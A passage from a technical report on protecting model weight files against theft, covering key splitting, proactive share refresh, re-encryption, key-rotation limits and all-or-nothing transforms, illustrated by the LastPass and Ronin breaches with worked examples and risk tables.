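That second figure is probably too optimistic, because the four employees were not independent. They all kept the key in the same product, run by their employer. According to the ICO, LastPass employees also commonly linked their private and work accounts, so that one master password opened both. The ICO fined LastPass about £1.2 million for allowing this and for letting senior staff open their work accounts on personal devices. A threshold would have forced the attacker to target three employees, but the same method might have worked on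 each.

The theft also involved a key that LastPass had split. For business customers who logged in through their employer's identity system, LastPass used a hidden master password made up of two or more random strings stored in different places. In December 2022, Toubba assured them that the attacker had no access to these strings and that customers didn't need to do anything. Ten weeks later, Toubba (2023) reported in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that another stolen backup had contained one of the strings, called K2. LastPass had encrypted that backup and stored its decryption key separately, but the attacker had taken that key too.

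These customers were in the position of an owner whose ciphertext and some of whose key shares have been stolen. The piece held by the customer's own identity provider was not in LastPass's backups and still protected the vault, but the attacker needed fewer additional pieces than the customers had been told. An owner who doesn't know which shares an attacker already has will likewise overestimate how many more the attacker needs.

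The attacker kept copying data until 22 September, but the first security alert from this second break-in came on 15 October. LastPass's security team learned of the alert only on 2 November, because it went to a mailing list whose members were almost all staff of its sister company, and nobody was sure who should investigate. A file's size helps its owner detect a theft only if somebody is monitoring the place where the file is stored. However, the attacker took customer records and password vaults, so we can't infer from this case how a laboratory's monitoring would respond to 2 TB leaving its store.

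### Guessing passwords years after the theft

The passwords inside the stolen vaults had another layer of encryption, with a key that LastPass calculated from each customer's master password. Toubba warned that the attacker might try to guess the master passwords, but said this would take millions of years for a customer who had followed the company's default settings. Indiana University (2023) told its staff and students that an attacker can keep guessing against a downloaded vault even after its owner changes the master password.

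There is some evidence that this happened. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported on a US court filing about the theft of $150 million in cryptocurrency in January 2024. Investigators wrote that they had probable cause to believe the thieves had used a password from the victim's online password manager. Security researchers had already linked dozens of other thefts to the LastPass breach. Many of those victims had relatively simple master passwords and old accounts, for which LastPass had used settings that made each guess take less computation. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, dates the latest thefts to late 2025.

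LastPass replied that it had seen no conclusive evidence of a connection, and the ICO found no evidence that anyone had read the vaults' encrypted contents. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof. Still, the victims had old accounts and simple passwords, as one would expect if the thieves were guessing passwords. If the researchers are right, the 2022 theft was still causing new losses three years later.

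A weight file encrypted with a random 256-bit key does not have this weakness. The model's owner is at risk if the key is derived from something a person can remember, or if a holder protects a key share with a weak password and leaves the encrypted share where an attacker can copy it. In the second case, the attacker may not be able to check a guess for one share alone, but with the ciphertext and three such shares, the attacker can try combinations of passwords and test each resulting key.

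### Ronin: five keys from one break-in

The Ronin bridge, which moves cryptocurrency between the Ethereum network and a network built for the game Axie Infinity, did have a threshold. Nine computers, called validators, each had a signing key, and the bridge paid out money when five had signed. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the digital dollar USDC, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

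Each validator had its own complete key, and nobody had to combine the keys, so this was not secret sharing. But the quorum rule was the same, so the theft shows how an attacker can satisfy such a rule without defeating five separate defences.

The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the attacker deceived one Sky Mavis employee, entered the company's network and reached all four from there. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to another organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it to get that signature through Sky Mavis's systems.

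The same 5% chance per year illustrates how much these connections matter:

| How the nine keys are held | Chance of losing five within a year |
|---|---|
| Nine independent organisations | 1 in 30,000 |
| Four keys with one company, five with independent organisations | 1 in 88 |
| As above, but the company can also obtain a fifth signature | 1 in 20 |

In the last case, the threshold of five adds almost no protection, because the attacker only has to break into one company, just as if that company had kept a single key.

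Ronin said it had chosen a threshold of five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. An attacker in the same position would then have needed three more signatures, but the bridge would stop working if two validators failed. Sky Mavis also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months. The added validators make theft harder only if other organisations run them and Sky Mavis cannot sign for them.

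A key holder would be giving a permission much like Axie DAO's if it kept its share on a server that released the share automatically whenever the laboratory's recovery system requested it. An attacker who controlled the recovery system could then get the share without breaking into the holder's systems. The holder counts as independent only if it checks each request in a way the laboratory's systems cannot imitate, such as by calling a known person.

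Sky Mavis discovered the theft from the bridge after six days, when a user could not withdraw money that was no longer there. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so no shortage would reveal the theft. Sky Mavis could also promise to reimburse its users, whereas a laboratory cannot undo the release of its weights. The signatures moved the money directly, so the attacker did not need to steal any data beforehand, and the case is not evidence of how difficult stealing the stored data would be for a model.

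### Counting break-ins instead of holders

The security of the 2 TB file depends on how many separate break-ins an attacker needs to get three shares. With five independent holders, the attacker needs three. If the laboratory keeps three of the shares in different offices but manages them all with the same administrator account, one break-in is enough, and the attacker's chance of success within a year rises from 1 in 860 to 1 in 20.

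Different addresses are therefore not enough, because holders may depend on the same login service, backup system or software supplier that could expose several shares at once. A government might also be able to compel several holders in its country to hand over their shares. Smith and colleagues describe POTSHARDS, an archive that applies Shamir's scheme to whole files and places each share with a separately administered storage provider, so that no single provider has to be trusted.

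A laboratory could store shares of the weight file with five cloud companies, but if one employee opened all five accounts, that employee's laptop might give access to every share. To prevent this, the companies would have to refuse requests from the laboratory's ordinary accounts and require separate approval for each share. The laboratory has more choices for shares of the key. It can give them in sealed envelopes to a director, a lawyer, a bank and two people at other organisations, and few break-ins would reach more than one envelope.

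## Can refreshing shares or changing the key undo an earlier theft?

The owner can't take back data that an attacker has already copied, but can sometimes make it useless. Refreshing the shares, which means replacing them all with new shares of the same secret, makes one or two stolen shares worthless, whether they are shares of the file or of the key. It does not protect a stolen ciphertext, because any three of the new key shares can still decrypt it. To make that copy unreadable, the owner must encrypt the model again under a new key, so that the model isn't lost, and then destroy the old key.

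### An attacker who moves between holders

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) introduced the mobile adversary, or mobile attacker, from the previous section in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, while looking for a defence against computer viruses. In their model, the attacker has a fixed number of pebbles and chooses which machines to put them on at the start of each round. A pebble lets the attacker read everything on that machine and make it misbehave.

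A mobile attacker who controls only one machine at a time can still collect three ordinary shares in three rounds. Ostrovsky and Yung's machines therefore keep replacing their shares, so that shares from different times cannot be combined. Their proof assumes that somebody detects infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, and restarts them with clean software and fresh random numbers. The machines must also be able to erase data, because Ostrovsky and Yung wrote that protection against a mobile attacker is impossible without erasure.

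*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk et al., 1995) turned this into a practical method for long-lived secrets. It divides the secret's lifetime into periods, such as days or weeks, and the holders refresh their shares at the start of each one. If a secret must be protected for five years and the holders refresh their shares every week, an attacker has one week to break into enough of them instead of five years.

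### Adding shares of zero

The holders can refresh their shares without rebuilding the secret. Each holder splits zero into five shares, one for each holder, and everyone adds the shares they receive to their old share. This adds only zeros to the secret, so it does not change.

In the small example of Krawczyk's scheme, the key was 7 and the holders had the shares 11, 8, 11, 7 and 9. To refresh them, each holder draws a random parabola that is zero at x = 0, and sends every other holder its height at that holder's number (all modulo 13):

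| | Parabola | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Holder 4 | Holder 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 7 + x + 3x² | 11 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| From holder 1 | 2x + 5x² | 7 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| From holder 2 | 6x + 3x² | 9 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| From holder 3 | 3x + x² | 4 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| From holder 4 | 11x + 4x² | 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| From holder 5 | x + 9x² | 10 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
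| New share | 7 + 11x + 12x² | 4 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Each holder adds up one column. Holder 1, for instance, gets 11 + 7 + 9 + 4 + 2 + 10 = 43, which is 4 modulo 13. The holders then erase their old shares and all the numbers they used. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key from the new shares with the same formula as before: 3·4 − 3·12 + 5 = −19, which is 7 modulo 13.

Suppose a thief took the old shares of holders 1 and 2, which are 11 and 8, and breaks into holder 3 after the refresh. Combining them with holder 3's new share gives 33 − 24 + 5 = 14, or 1 modulo 13, which is the wrong key. To get the right key, the thief would have to know how much the refresh changed holder 3's share. That change could be any number from 0 to 12, so the key could be too. Even someone who recorded and decrypted all the messages sent to holder 3 would not know the total change, because part of it, the 5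 that holder 3 contributed to its own share, never left holder 3's machine.

If holder 3 forgot to erase its old share, the thief finds that share, 11, as well as the new one, 5. The thief then has all the old shares and can compute 33 − 24 + 11 = 20, which modulo 13 is the key, 7. An attacker inside a holder's machine during the refresh also sees both shares, so Herzberg and colleagues count that holder as compromised in the periods before and after the refresh.

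### When a holder cheats or drops out

A dishonest holder could use the refresh to destroy the key. If holder 4 dealt the parabola 3 + 11x + 4x² instead of 11x + 4x², every new share would be 3 higher and the key would become 10. The new shares would still be consistent with each other, so the owner would notice only when the model decrypted to nonsense. By then the honest holders would have erased their shares of the real key.

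Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with Feldman's scheme. Each holder publishes a value calculated from each coefficient of its parabola. The others can use these values to check the numbers they receive and confirm that the parabola is zero at x = 0, but they cannot feasibly calculate the coefficients. If holder 2 complains about a number from holder 4, holder 4 has to reveal it and show that it matches the encrypted message sent earlier. Everybody can then see which of the two is lying, and they leave holder 4's parabola out of the sum if holder 4 cheated. The method works as long as fewer than half the holders are dishonest, which allows two out of five.

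A holder who misses a refresh, or whose machine was wiped and restarted, needs a new share that fits the others. Rebuilding the key to calculate that share would expose the key, so the other holders mask their own shares with random parabolas that are zero at the missing holder's number, and send the results to that holder. The holder can calculate the missing share from these results but learns nothing about the other shares.

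The holders also need new private keys for their messages in each period, because a thief with an old key could impersonate them. Each holder signs its new public key with its old private key. If a thief also announces a key in that holder's name, there will be two different announcements with valid signatures, which proves that someone has broken in.

*On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) describes two attacks on refreshing with shares of zero in the information-theoretic setting, and proves conditions under which the method is secure. It also reports that neither this method nor one in which the holders re-share their own shares is secure against a mobile attacker. Herzberg and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, so the results may not conflict, but an owner should not assume that a home-made variant is secure.

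The protocol also requires a common clock and messages that arrive on time, which an attacker who can delay messages might exploit. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a version for networks where the holders cannot rely on timing.

### 40 TB for the file, 640 bytes for the key

Each of the n holders sends the other n − 1 a number as long as the secret, so one refresh of whole-file shares requires n(n − 1)|W| of traffic. With five holders and a 2 TB file, this is 20 × 2 TB = 40 TB. Refreshing a 32-byte key takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, plus signatures and other small additions. The table gives the amounts without these additions:

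| | Whole-file shares | Key shares |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic for one refresh | 40 TB | 640 bytes |
| Random data for one refresh | 20 TB | 320 bytes |
| Traffic for weekly refreshes over a year | 2,080 TB | 33 KB |
| Traffic to replace one holder's lost share | 32 TB | 512 bytes |

Each holder has to send 8 TB of file data, which takes 1 hour 47 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 18 hours at 1 gigabit.

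A slow refresh is also less secure, because an attacker who breaks in before it ends can still find old shares. Smith and colleagues warned that refreshing many stored objects quickly may be impractical.

The owner could reduce the traffic to 24 TB by having only three holders deal shares of zero, if the attacker controls no more than two holders and only reads their data. Collecting three shares, rebuilding the file and dealing five new shares would take only 16 TB, but it would put a complete copy of the weights on one machine, where an attacker could steal it.

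In *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, Subbiah and Blough (2005) proposed a way to refresh shares with much less work. The servers keep one extra secret that no user knows and refresh only that secret. Each server then adds its new share of the secret to its shares of everything else. If every byte of the weight file were treated as a separate object, the refresh traffic would shrink to a few bytes.

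This would not work for a weight file. Each holder adds the same number to its share of every byte, so the difference between its shares of any two bytes stays the same. An attacker with two old shares of the file and one new share from a third holder can therefore combine these differences to learn how much each byte of the file differs from the first. The attacker can then recover the entire file by trying the 256 possible values of the first byte. The same calculation seems to disprove Subbiah and Blough's own claim that a user who can read one stored secret cannot obtain another. Treating the file as a single object avoids the leak, but the extra secret is then 2 TB long and the refresh takes 40 TB again.

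Key shares are small, so the owner can have them refreshed as often as they like unless the holders keep them offline. A director who keeps a share in a sealed envelope cannot take part in a weekly protocol, and connecting the share to a network would expose it to new attacks. Such holders could meet once a year, or exchange the refresh numbers on smart cards and add them to their shares on a small computer that never goes online.

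### How much regular refresh lowers the risk

The calculation below again assumes that an attacker has a 5% chance per year of breaking into each holder. If p is the chance for one holder during a given time, the chance of getting at least three of the five shares is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Without refreshes, old shares stay valid, so p is the chance that a given share is stolen at any time during the whole period. Over five years, p is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, and the attacker has an 8.0% chance of getting three shares. With yearly refreshes, the attacker has to get all three within the same year, so p is 5% and the attacker's chance of success is 0.116% each year, or about 0.6% over five years.

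| Refresh | Chance of losing the key within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0% | 75% |
| Every year | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Every month | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Every week | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The lower rows should not be taken literally, because their assumptions become less realistic as the periods get shorter. The calculation assumes that break-ins are independent and equally likely at any time, that every holder completes each refresh and erases the old share, and that the attacker loses access to a holder before the next refresh.

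An attacker who stays inside a holder's system receives each new share when the holder does. If nobody ever discovers the break-ins, the chance over five years is 8.0% no matter how often the holders refresh. The owner therefore also has to clean or replace the holders' machines, preferably before each refresh and without waiting for signs of an attack.

Refreshing the shares also does not help when holders are connected. If three holders share an administrator account, an attacker who breaks into it gets three current shares at once.

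### Which thefts a refresh can undo

Refreshing the shares can fully undo the theft of one or two of them, whether they are shares of the weight file or of the key, as long as the other holders have erased their old shares. In the previous section, a thief with one file share had a 1 in 71 chance of completing a quorum within a year. After a refresh, the stolen 2 TB share is useless and the chance returns to 1 in 860.

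Refreshing the shares does not make a stolen ciphertext useless, because it changes neither the ciphertext nor the key. In the example, the key is still 7, so three of the new shares can still decrypt a ciphertext stolen years ago. If the attacker already has the ciphertext, the table above also gives the chance that they read the model.

Regular refreshes keep this chance low, but it keeps growing as long as the key exists. With yearly refreshes, it reaches 5.6% after fifty years. Sharing the whole file with yearly refreshes carries the same risk, because the attacker also needs three shares from the same period, but the holders would have to exchange 40 TB a year instead of 640 bytes.

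### Re-encryption only helps if the old key disappears

The owner can also re-encrypt the model under a new key and share that key among the holders. Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes*, point out that for data in the cloud this may mean downloading everything, re-encrypting it and uploading it. A 2 TB file takes at least 27 minutes each way over a 10-gigabit connection.

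Re-encryption protects the new ciphertext from anyone who has the old key, but that key still decrypts the old ciphertext, which contains the same weights. Smith and colleagues therefore say that re-encryption does nothing for data already stolen. They were mainly concerned with broken ciphers, where destroying the key would not help because an attacker can decrypt the data without it. If the cipher is sound, the stolen ciphertext becomes unreadable once no copy of the old key exists anywhere. Re-encryption lets the owner destroy the old key without losing access to the model.

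Wrapping the old ciphertext in a second layer of encryption would not be enough. It would avoid exposing the weights during the change, but the owner could not destroy the old key, because they would still need it to remove the inner layer.

Destroying a shared key means leaving fewer than three of its shares within the attacker's reach. This includes shares the attacker already has and any that the attacker could still find, such as those in a holder's backups. With five holders, at least three whose shares the attacker does not have must erase every copy. In general, the number is n − t + 1, so a two-of-five scheme would require four. The last column below shows the chance that enough copies survive to rebuild the key, assuming that each holder has a 10% chance of overlooking one:

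| Old key shares the attacker has | Holders who must erase theirs | Chance that enough copies survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any three of the five | 0.9% |
| One | Three of the other four | 5% |
| Two | All of the other three | 27% |
| Three or more | Erasure cannot help | 100% |

Earlier refreshes make the key easier to destroy, because forgotten copies of shares from different periods can't be combined to recover it. If recovery takes three shares, a backup of holder 1's share from 2027 and backups of two other holders' shares from 2028 are not enough. Three holders' backups from the same period would be enough, so the owner has to count forgotten copies separately for each period.

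After a theft, the holders should therefore refresh their key shares immediately, which takes little time and stops the attacker from combining newly stolen shares with earlier ones. The owner can then re-encrypt the model, share the new key, and check that several groups of three holders can recover the file. Only then should the holders destroy all shares of the old key. If the attacker reaches a quorum before then, they can read the stolen copy permanently.

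The machine that re-encrypts the model temporarily holds the complete old key. If a copy remains in its memory, an automatic backup or an error log, erasing the old shares doesn't protect against someone who finds that copy, because they can use the key without a quorum.

The same count applies to whole-file sharing. If three of the five holders destroy their 2 TB shares and the attacker has copied none of those three, nobody can rebuild the file from the other two. With key sharing, the attacker still has the complete ciphertext after the key is destroyed, but can't read it unless the cipher is broken. It is also easier to destroy every copy of 32 bytes on a card than of 2 TB in a data centre that makes its own backups.

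### Rotating a wrapping key does not change the data key

Many owners leave their keys with a cloud company's key-management service. These services commonly use two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key, which stays with the service, encrypts the data key. The owner stores the encrypted data key with the file.

These services also offer key rotation, which replaces only the wrapping key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states in its documentation that rotation neither changes the data keys nor re-encrypts the data. It adds, "Key rotation will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key." A thief who has the ciphertext and the data key can therefore open the file no matter how often the owner rotates the wrapping key.

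Rotation does not destroy the old wrapping key either. AWS keeps all earlier versions until the customer deletes the whole key, so that customers can still read their old data. AWS concludes that rotation adds no security, and recommends it only to customers whose regulations or contracts require it. Customers can also replace a wrapping key with a new one, but AWS's *Rotate keys manually* tells them to keep the original enabled for data already encrypted with it. To change the key that protects a file in Amazon's S3 storage, the customer has to read the file and write it again.

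In *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (2017), Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues found that systems of this kind at Amazon and Google did not provide full key rotation, and they questioned the systems' security after a key compromise. These systems still help control who may use a data key, and an owner can rotate the wrapping key without re-encrypting terabytes of data.

Deleting the wrapping key can make a stolen file unreadable, but only if nobody has an unwrapped copy of the data key. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, losing a wrapping key doesn't affect a data key until somebody needs to unwrap the data key again. A server with the unwrapped data key in memory can still decrypt the file, as can a thief who has a copy of that key.

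The same problem arises if the owner shares a wrapping key, rather than the data key, among five holders. Even if the holders replaced the wrapping key, shared the new one and erased every share of the old one, a thief with the data key could still read the stolen file.

### One key for each version of the model

Krawczyk warned about reused keys when discussing key escrow, in which citizens leave shares of their keys with several agencies so that the agencies can jointly read a suspect's messages. Once the agencies reconstruct a key, they can read every message encrypted with it, so he preferred sharing each message separately, which his short shares made practical.

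If a developer encrypts thirty daily checkpoints with one key, recovering any one of them puts the key for all thirty on the recovery machine. If that key leaks, a thief can open every stolen checkpoint and any that the developer later encrypts with it. Before destroying the key after a theft, the developer would have to re-encrypt all thirty checkpoints. They total 60 TB, so at 10 gigabits per second this takes at least 13 hours of downloading and as much uploading.

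The developer should therefore use a new random key for each version of the weights. Each of the five holders would keep thirty key shares, totaling 960 bytes, and one refresh would take 19 KB of traffic. The developer could open or re-encrypt one version without affecting the others, and could retire an old version by having the holders erase its key shares. Encrypting all thirty keys with one shared wrapping key would save less than a kilobyte per holder, but one key would again be enough to decrypt every version.

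Separate keys do not help against an attacker who compromises three holders at once, because each holder has a share of every key. The developer could limit the damage by using different holders for the most valuable versions. Promptly destroying the keys of old versions also helps, since an attacker cannot take shares that the holders no longer have.

### Nobody can prove that a copy is gone

Refreshing and re-encryption both depend on holders erasing their old shares. The protocol of Herzberg and colleagues can check that the new shares are correct, but it relies on the holders to erase the old ones safely. Although a holder can prove that it has a share by using it, no calculation or message can prove that it has erased every copy of an old one.

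Even an honest holder may not know whether every copy of an old share is gone, because an ordinary computer can leave copies in its memory, in a swap file or in parts of a solid-state disk that its software can no longer reach. A 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* defines sanitising a storage device as making access to its data infeasible "for a given level of effort", which does not guarantee that the data are gone.

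One technique in the guidelines is cryptographic erase, in which the owner of an encrypted disk destroys the key instead of overwriting the data. Destroying the key to a stolen ciphertext works the same way, except that the thief holds the encrypted data. NIST (2025) announced that the final version of the guidelines, released in September, adds guidance on how to erase keys and when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the device. A key shared among five organisations is managed outside the thief's device, and the owner has to trust every place that has ever held one of its shares.

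The owner can make erasure more believable by limiting from the start where each share can be stored. A holder could keep its share in a security chip that blocks export, although the owner then has to trust the manufacturer's erase function. Witnesses can watch paper or a smart card being destroyed, but they cannot tell whether somebody photographed the paper beforehand.

Holders should also not back up their shares. The scheme already tolerates two lost shares, and the other holders can replace a lost key share with about 512 bytes of traffic. A backup therefore adds little protection against loss and creates another copy to find and destroy.

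A dishonest holder may deliberately keep old shares. One or two such holders cannot decrypt the stolen ciphertext on their own, and three could already have rebuilt the key while it was in use. The more likely failure is that three honest holders each overlook an old copy of their share, and years later an attacker who kept the ciphertext finds all three copies.

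## Can encryption make a stolen ciphertext useless even when the key leaks?

Refreshing shares and changing keys no longer help once an attacker has both the ciphertext and its key. Some encryption methods still protect the weights after the key leaks, but only if the attacker is missing part of the ciphertext.

Ordinary encryption does not protect a stolen ciphertext once the key leaks. In counter mode, a common way to encrypt large files, the cipher turns the key and a counter into random-looking blocks of 16 bytes and adds them to the file. Anyone with the key can decrypt each block without the others, so a thief with the key and a tenth of the ciphertext can read a tenth of the weights. Kapusta and Memmi (2018), in *PE-AONT*, point out that this weakness affects modern versions of Krawczyk's scheme. These versions use systematic codes, whose first fragments are pieces of the ciphertext.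 In the running example, the key and one of those fragments would let a thief read 667 GB of weights, a third of the file.

### Rivest's all-or-nothing transform

In *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (1997), Rivest proposed a way to make every block depend on all the others. He was worried about short keys, because export rules could restrict users to 40 bits. An attacker trying every key can normally test each guess by decrypting just one block, and Rivest wanted each test to require the whole message.

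An all-or-nothing transform scrambles a file reversibly and is fast in both directions. If even one block of the output is missing, nobody can feasibly calculate anything about any block of the original. The transform has no secret key, so anyone with the complete output can undo it.

Rivest's version encrypts the file under a fresh random key. It then calculates a hash from all the encrypted blocks, adds the hash to the key, and appends the result as a final block. To decrypt the file, the reader recalculates the hash and subtracts it from the final block to get the key.

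In the earlier example, the key was 7 and the nine-number ciphertext was 12, 1, 7, 3, 11, 2, 11, 7, 10. A toy hash of the ciphertext is the sum of its numbers modulo 13. The sum is 64, so the hash is 12. The dealer adds the key to the hash, which gives 19, or 6 modulo 13, and appends the 6 to the ciphertext. Anyone with all ten numbers can recover the key by calculating 6 − 12 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13. Someone who is missing the fourth number knows only that the key is 10 minus that number, modulo 13, so the key could still be anything from 0 to 12.

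Anyone can undo the transform, so Rivest encrypted its output again under an ordinary secret key. The whole process takes about three times as long as encrypting once. In his example, an 8 MB message has about a million blocks, so a 40-bit key becomes as hard to guess as a 60-bit one.

The effect is larger for a 2 TB file, which has 125 billion blocks of 16 bytes. The previous attack on a key derived from eight random letters took 58 hours because the attacker could test a million passwords per second. With Rivest's method, each test would take one processor core at least ten minutes at the AES speed that Shor measured, and trying every password would take about four million years. An attacker with a million cores could finish in about four years, so a random 256-bit key is better protection.

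Rivest warned that with this method, one damaged block will probably damage the entire message. The owner of a weight file also couldn't read a single layer without first processing all 2 TB.

### AONT-RS has no key holders

Rivest noted that his transform is a form of secret sharing in which every block is a share and recovery requires all of them. AONT-RS, the storage method whose speeds appeared earlier, combines it with an erasure code so that recovery needs only some of the pieces. For three-of-five storage, the dealer follows these steps:

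1. Append a known value, called a canary, to the weight file.
2. Draw a random key and encrypt the file and canary with it.
3. Hash the entire ciphertext.
4. Combine the hash with the key by XOR and append the result, the masked key.
5. Cut the whole package into three fragments and calculate two more with a systematic code.

Any three fragments are enough to rebuild the package, calculate the hash, unmask the key and decrypt the file. If the canary has changed, at least one fragment was false, and the owner can try another group of three.

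Resch and Plank listed advantages over Krawczyk's scheme, including faster encoding, slightly shorter pieces and simpler replacement of lost ones. The owner also doesn't need a separate system for managing keys. *AONT-LT* (Baldi, Maturo and colleagues, 2014) reports that the storage service Symform used the method with 96 fragments, any 64 of which were enough to recover the data. The method was still unusual in 2024, when Smith and colleagues wrote that every other commercial archive they knew of simply used AES.

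However, AONT-RS lacks the second barrier that key sharing provides. Baldi and colleagues explain that the random key is internal to the transform, so authorised users do not share it as a secret. An attacker with three fragments can therefore read the model immediately. By the earlier estimate, the attacker's chance of getting three fragments within a year is 1 in 860, the same as in Krawczyk's scheme when each holder keeps a fragment and a key share together.

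Stolen fragments are also harder to make useless than stolen key shares. Refreshing five key shares takes 640 bytes, while replacing the fragments requires the owner to fetch 2 TB, package the weights again under a new random key and send out 3.33 TB of new fragments. The holders must then erase the old ones.

Smith and colleagues also object that if the cipher or the hash function is broken, an attacker can recover data from a single share. This is correct for the cipher, because the first three fragments are ordinary ciphertext. It is less convincing for the hash function, because a thief with one fragment is missing two thirds of the data that went into the hash, and most ways of breaking a hash function would not reveal its value for unknown data. A more immediate danger is that the random key leaks from the machine that made the package, since that key would also decrypt any of the first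 three fragments.

### Bastion keeps the key separate

A method called Bastion is designed for an attacker who already has the key. In *Securing Cloud Data in the New Attacker Model*, Karame, Soriente and colleagues (2014) assumed that an attacker could force operators to hand over their keys and also break into many, but not all, of the storage servers.

Bastion first encrypts the file in counter mode, starting the counter at a secret random value and storing this value as an extra block. It then replaces each block with the XOR of all the other blocks. A value XORed in twice cancels out.

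Suppose the ciphertext has four blocks, 12, 1, 7 and 3, each four bits long. The XOR of all four is 9. XORing each block with 9 gives the new blocks 5, 8, 14 and 10. The XOR of these is also 9, so anyone with all four can recover the originals by XORing each new block with 9. This works whenever the number of blocks is even.

Leaving out one block is not enough to protect the file. If the 10 is missing, XORing 5, 8 and 14 gives 3, the original fourth block. A thief who has the key and can guess the contents of that part of the file can use this block to calculate the starting value, and then decrypt everything.

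*Asymmetric All-or-nothing Transforms* (2021) explains that with two blocks missing, each original block could still have any value. The thief does know some relations between the blocks, such as, in the example, that the XOR of the first two originals is 13, which follows from the new blocks 5 and 8. With real 16-byte blocks, however, the thief would need the starting value to use such relations, and that value has 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A thief who has the key and all but 32 bytes of the 2 TB ciphertext should therefore learn nothing useful.

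The transform needs only two XOR operations per block. Karame and colleagues measured less than 5% more work than ordinary encryption. *Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (Kapusta, Memmi and Rambaud, 2019) reports about 19% on a laptop whose processor had special AES instructions, which made the encryption faster and so the XORs a larger part of the total. At Shor's AES speed, 19% would add about two minutes for 2 TB. The machine also must read the whole ciphertext before it can write the first new block, and this could take longer than the calculation.

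Kapusta and colleagues also found a gap in the security proof, which assumed that the output of counter mode looks random even to someone with the key. But an attacker who has the key and knows the contents of two blocks can calculate their counter values and check whether they are the right distance apart. Kapusta and colleagues proposed an assumption about the cipher that would repair the proof and called it reasonable. They did not report an attack on Bastion itself.

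### A second key among the fragment holders

Kapusta and colleagues' own scheme, SSAKE, combines each ciphertext block only with the one before it and splits the starting value among the storage sites. This halves the number of XORs, and the extra work fell to 7% in their test. SSAKE also needs only one pass over the file.

They designed the scheme so that recovery requires every site, but an owner could probably adapt it so that any three of five sites are enough. Their proof treats the cipher as ideal and allows the thief to have the key and the entire transformed ciphertext, as long as the starting value remains secret. The owner could therefore disperse the ciphertext in the usual way and split the starting value with Shamir's scheme. This is safer than dispersing Bastion's output, because Bastion's guarantee covers only missing blocks, and the last two fragments of a systematic code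 contain mixtures of blocks.

Another of their schemes, ROSSake, needs no transform. One version uses AES with a 256-bit key. The owner keeps 128 bits as the secret key and splits the other 128 among the sites that store the fragments. Nobody can decrypt anything without both halves. Kapusta and colleagues tested another version with Lake Keyak, an encryption scheme built from Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 hash standard. They found no overhead compared with encryption alone.

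For the 2 TB file, suppose five people hold shares of the key and five separate companies store the fragments. The table again assumes that each person and company has an independent 5% chance per year of being compromised, and that recovery takes three from each group. AONT-RS has no key holders, so only the companies matter.

| Method | What the key and one fragment reveal | What all fragments reveal without the key | Chance of losing a third of the file or more within a year |
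|---|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk's scheme with a systematic code | Up to a third of the weights | Nothing | 1 in 6,000 |
| AONT-RS | Nobody holds a key | The whole file | 1 in 860 |
| SSAKE or ROSSake, adapted to three of five | Nothing | Nothing | 1 in 750,000 |

An attacker could copy every fragment but none of the shares stored with them by intercepting the fragments on their way to the companies. With the adapted schemes, that attacker would still have to break into three companies as well as three key holders, whereas with Bastion they would need only the key.

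Faster methods can lose this protection. Kapusta and Memmi's PE-AONT saves time by leaving at least one fragment unencrypted and mixing it with the encrypted ones. Anyone who steals all the fragments can undo the mixing and read the unencrypted part without a key, which ordinary encryption would prevent.

### Thieves who can read everything but keep only part

Bastion assumes the attacker never sees the missing blocks. Malware on a storage server may be able to read the entire ciphertext but send out only a small part of it. Bastion doesn't help here, because the malware can undo the transform without the key and send out 100 GB of ordinary ciphertext. If the key leaks later, the attacker can decrypt those 100 GB.

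Stefan Dziembowski addressed this attacker in 2006 with forward-secure storage. In his definition, the attacker sees the complete ciphertext and can perform any calculation on it, but can keep only a digest much shorter than the ciphertext. The attacker then receives the key. The scheme is secure if the digest and the key together reveal nothing about the message.

His schemes turn even a short message into a huge ciphertext. In his example, the ciphertext is 5 GB and the attacker can keep 1 GB from it. To see why this could work, suppose a key picks 100 places in a 5 GB random string, and the numbers at those places together produce a mask that hides the message. A thief who keeps a fifth of the string without knowing the key has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of having kept all 100 places. A real scheme also has to withstand thieves who keep summaries computed from the string, such as sums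 of many of its parts.

An owner could use such a scheme to protect the weight file's 32-byte key. At Dziembowski's five-to-one ratio, stopping a thief who can keep 400 GB would add 2 TB of storage, for a total of 4 TB. This is feasible because most of the added data is random, and the owner just has to generate, store and read it. But a thief who keeps all of the added 2 TB can use the leaked key to recover the file's key, then decrypt whatever part of the weights they also kept.

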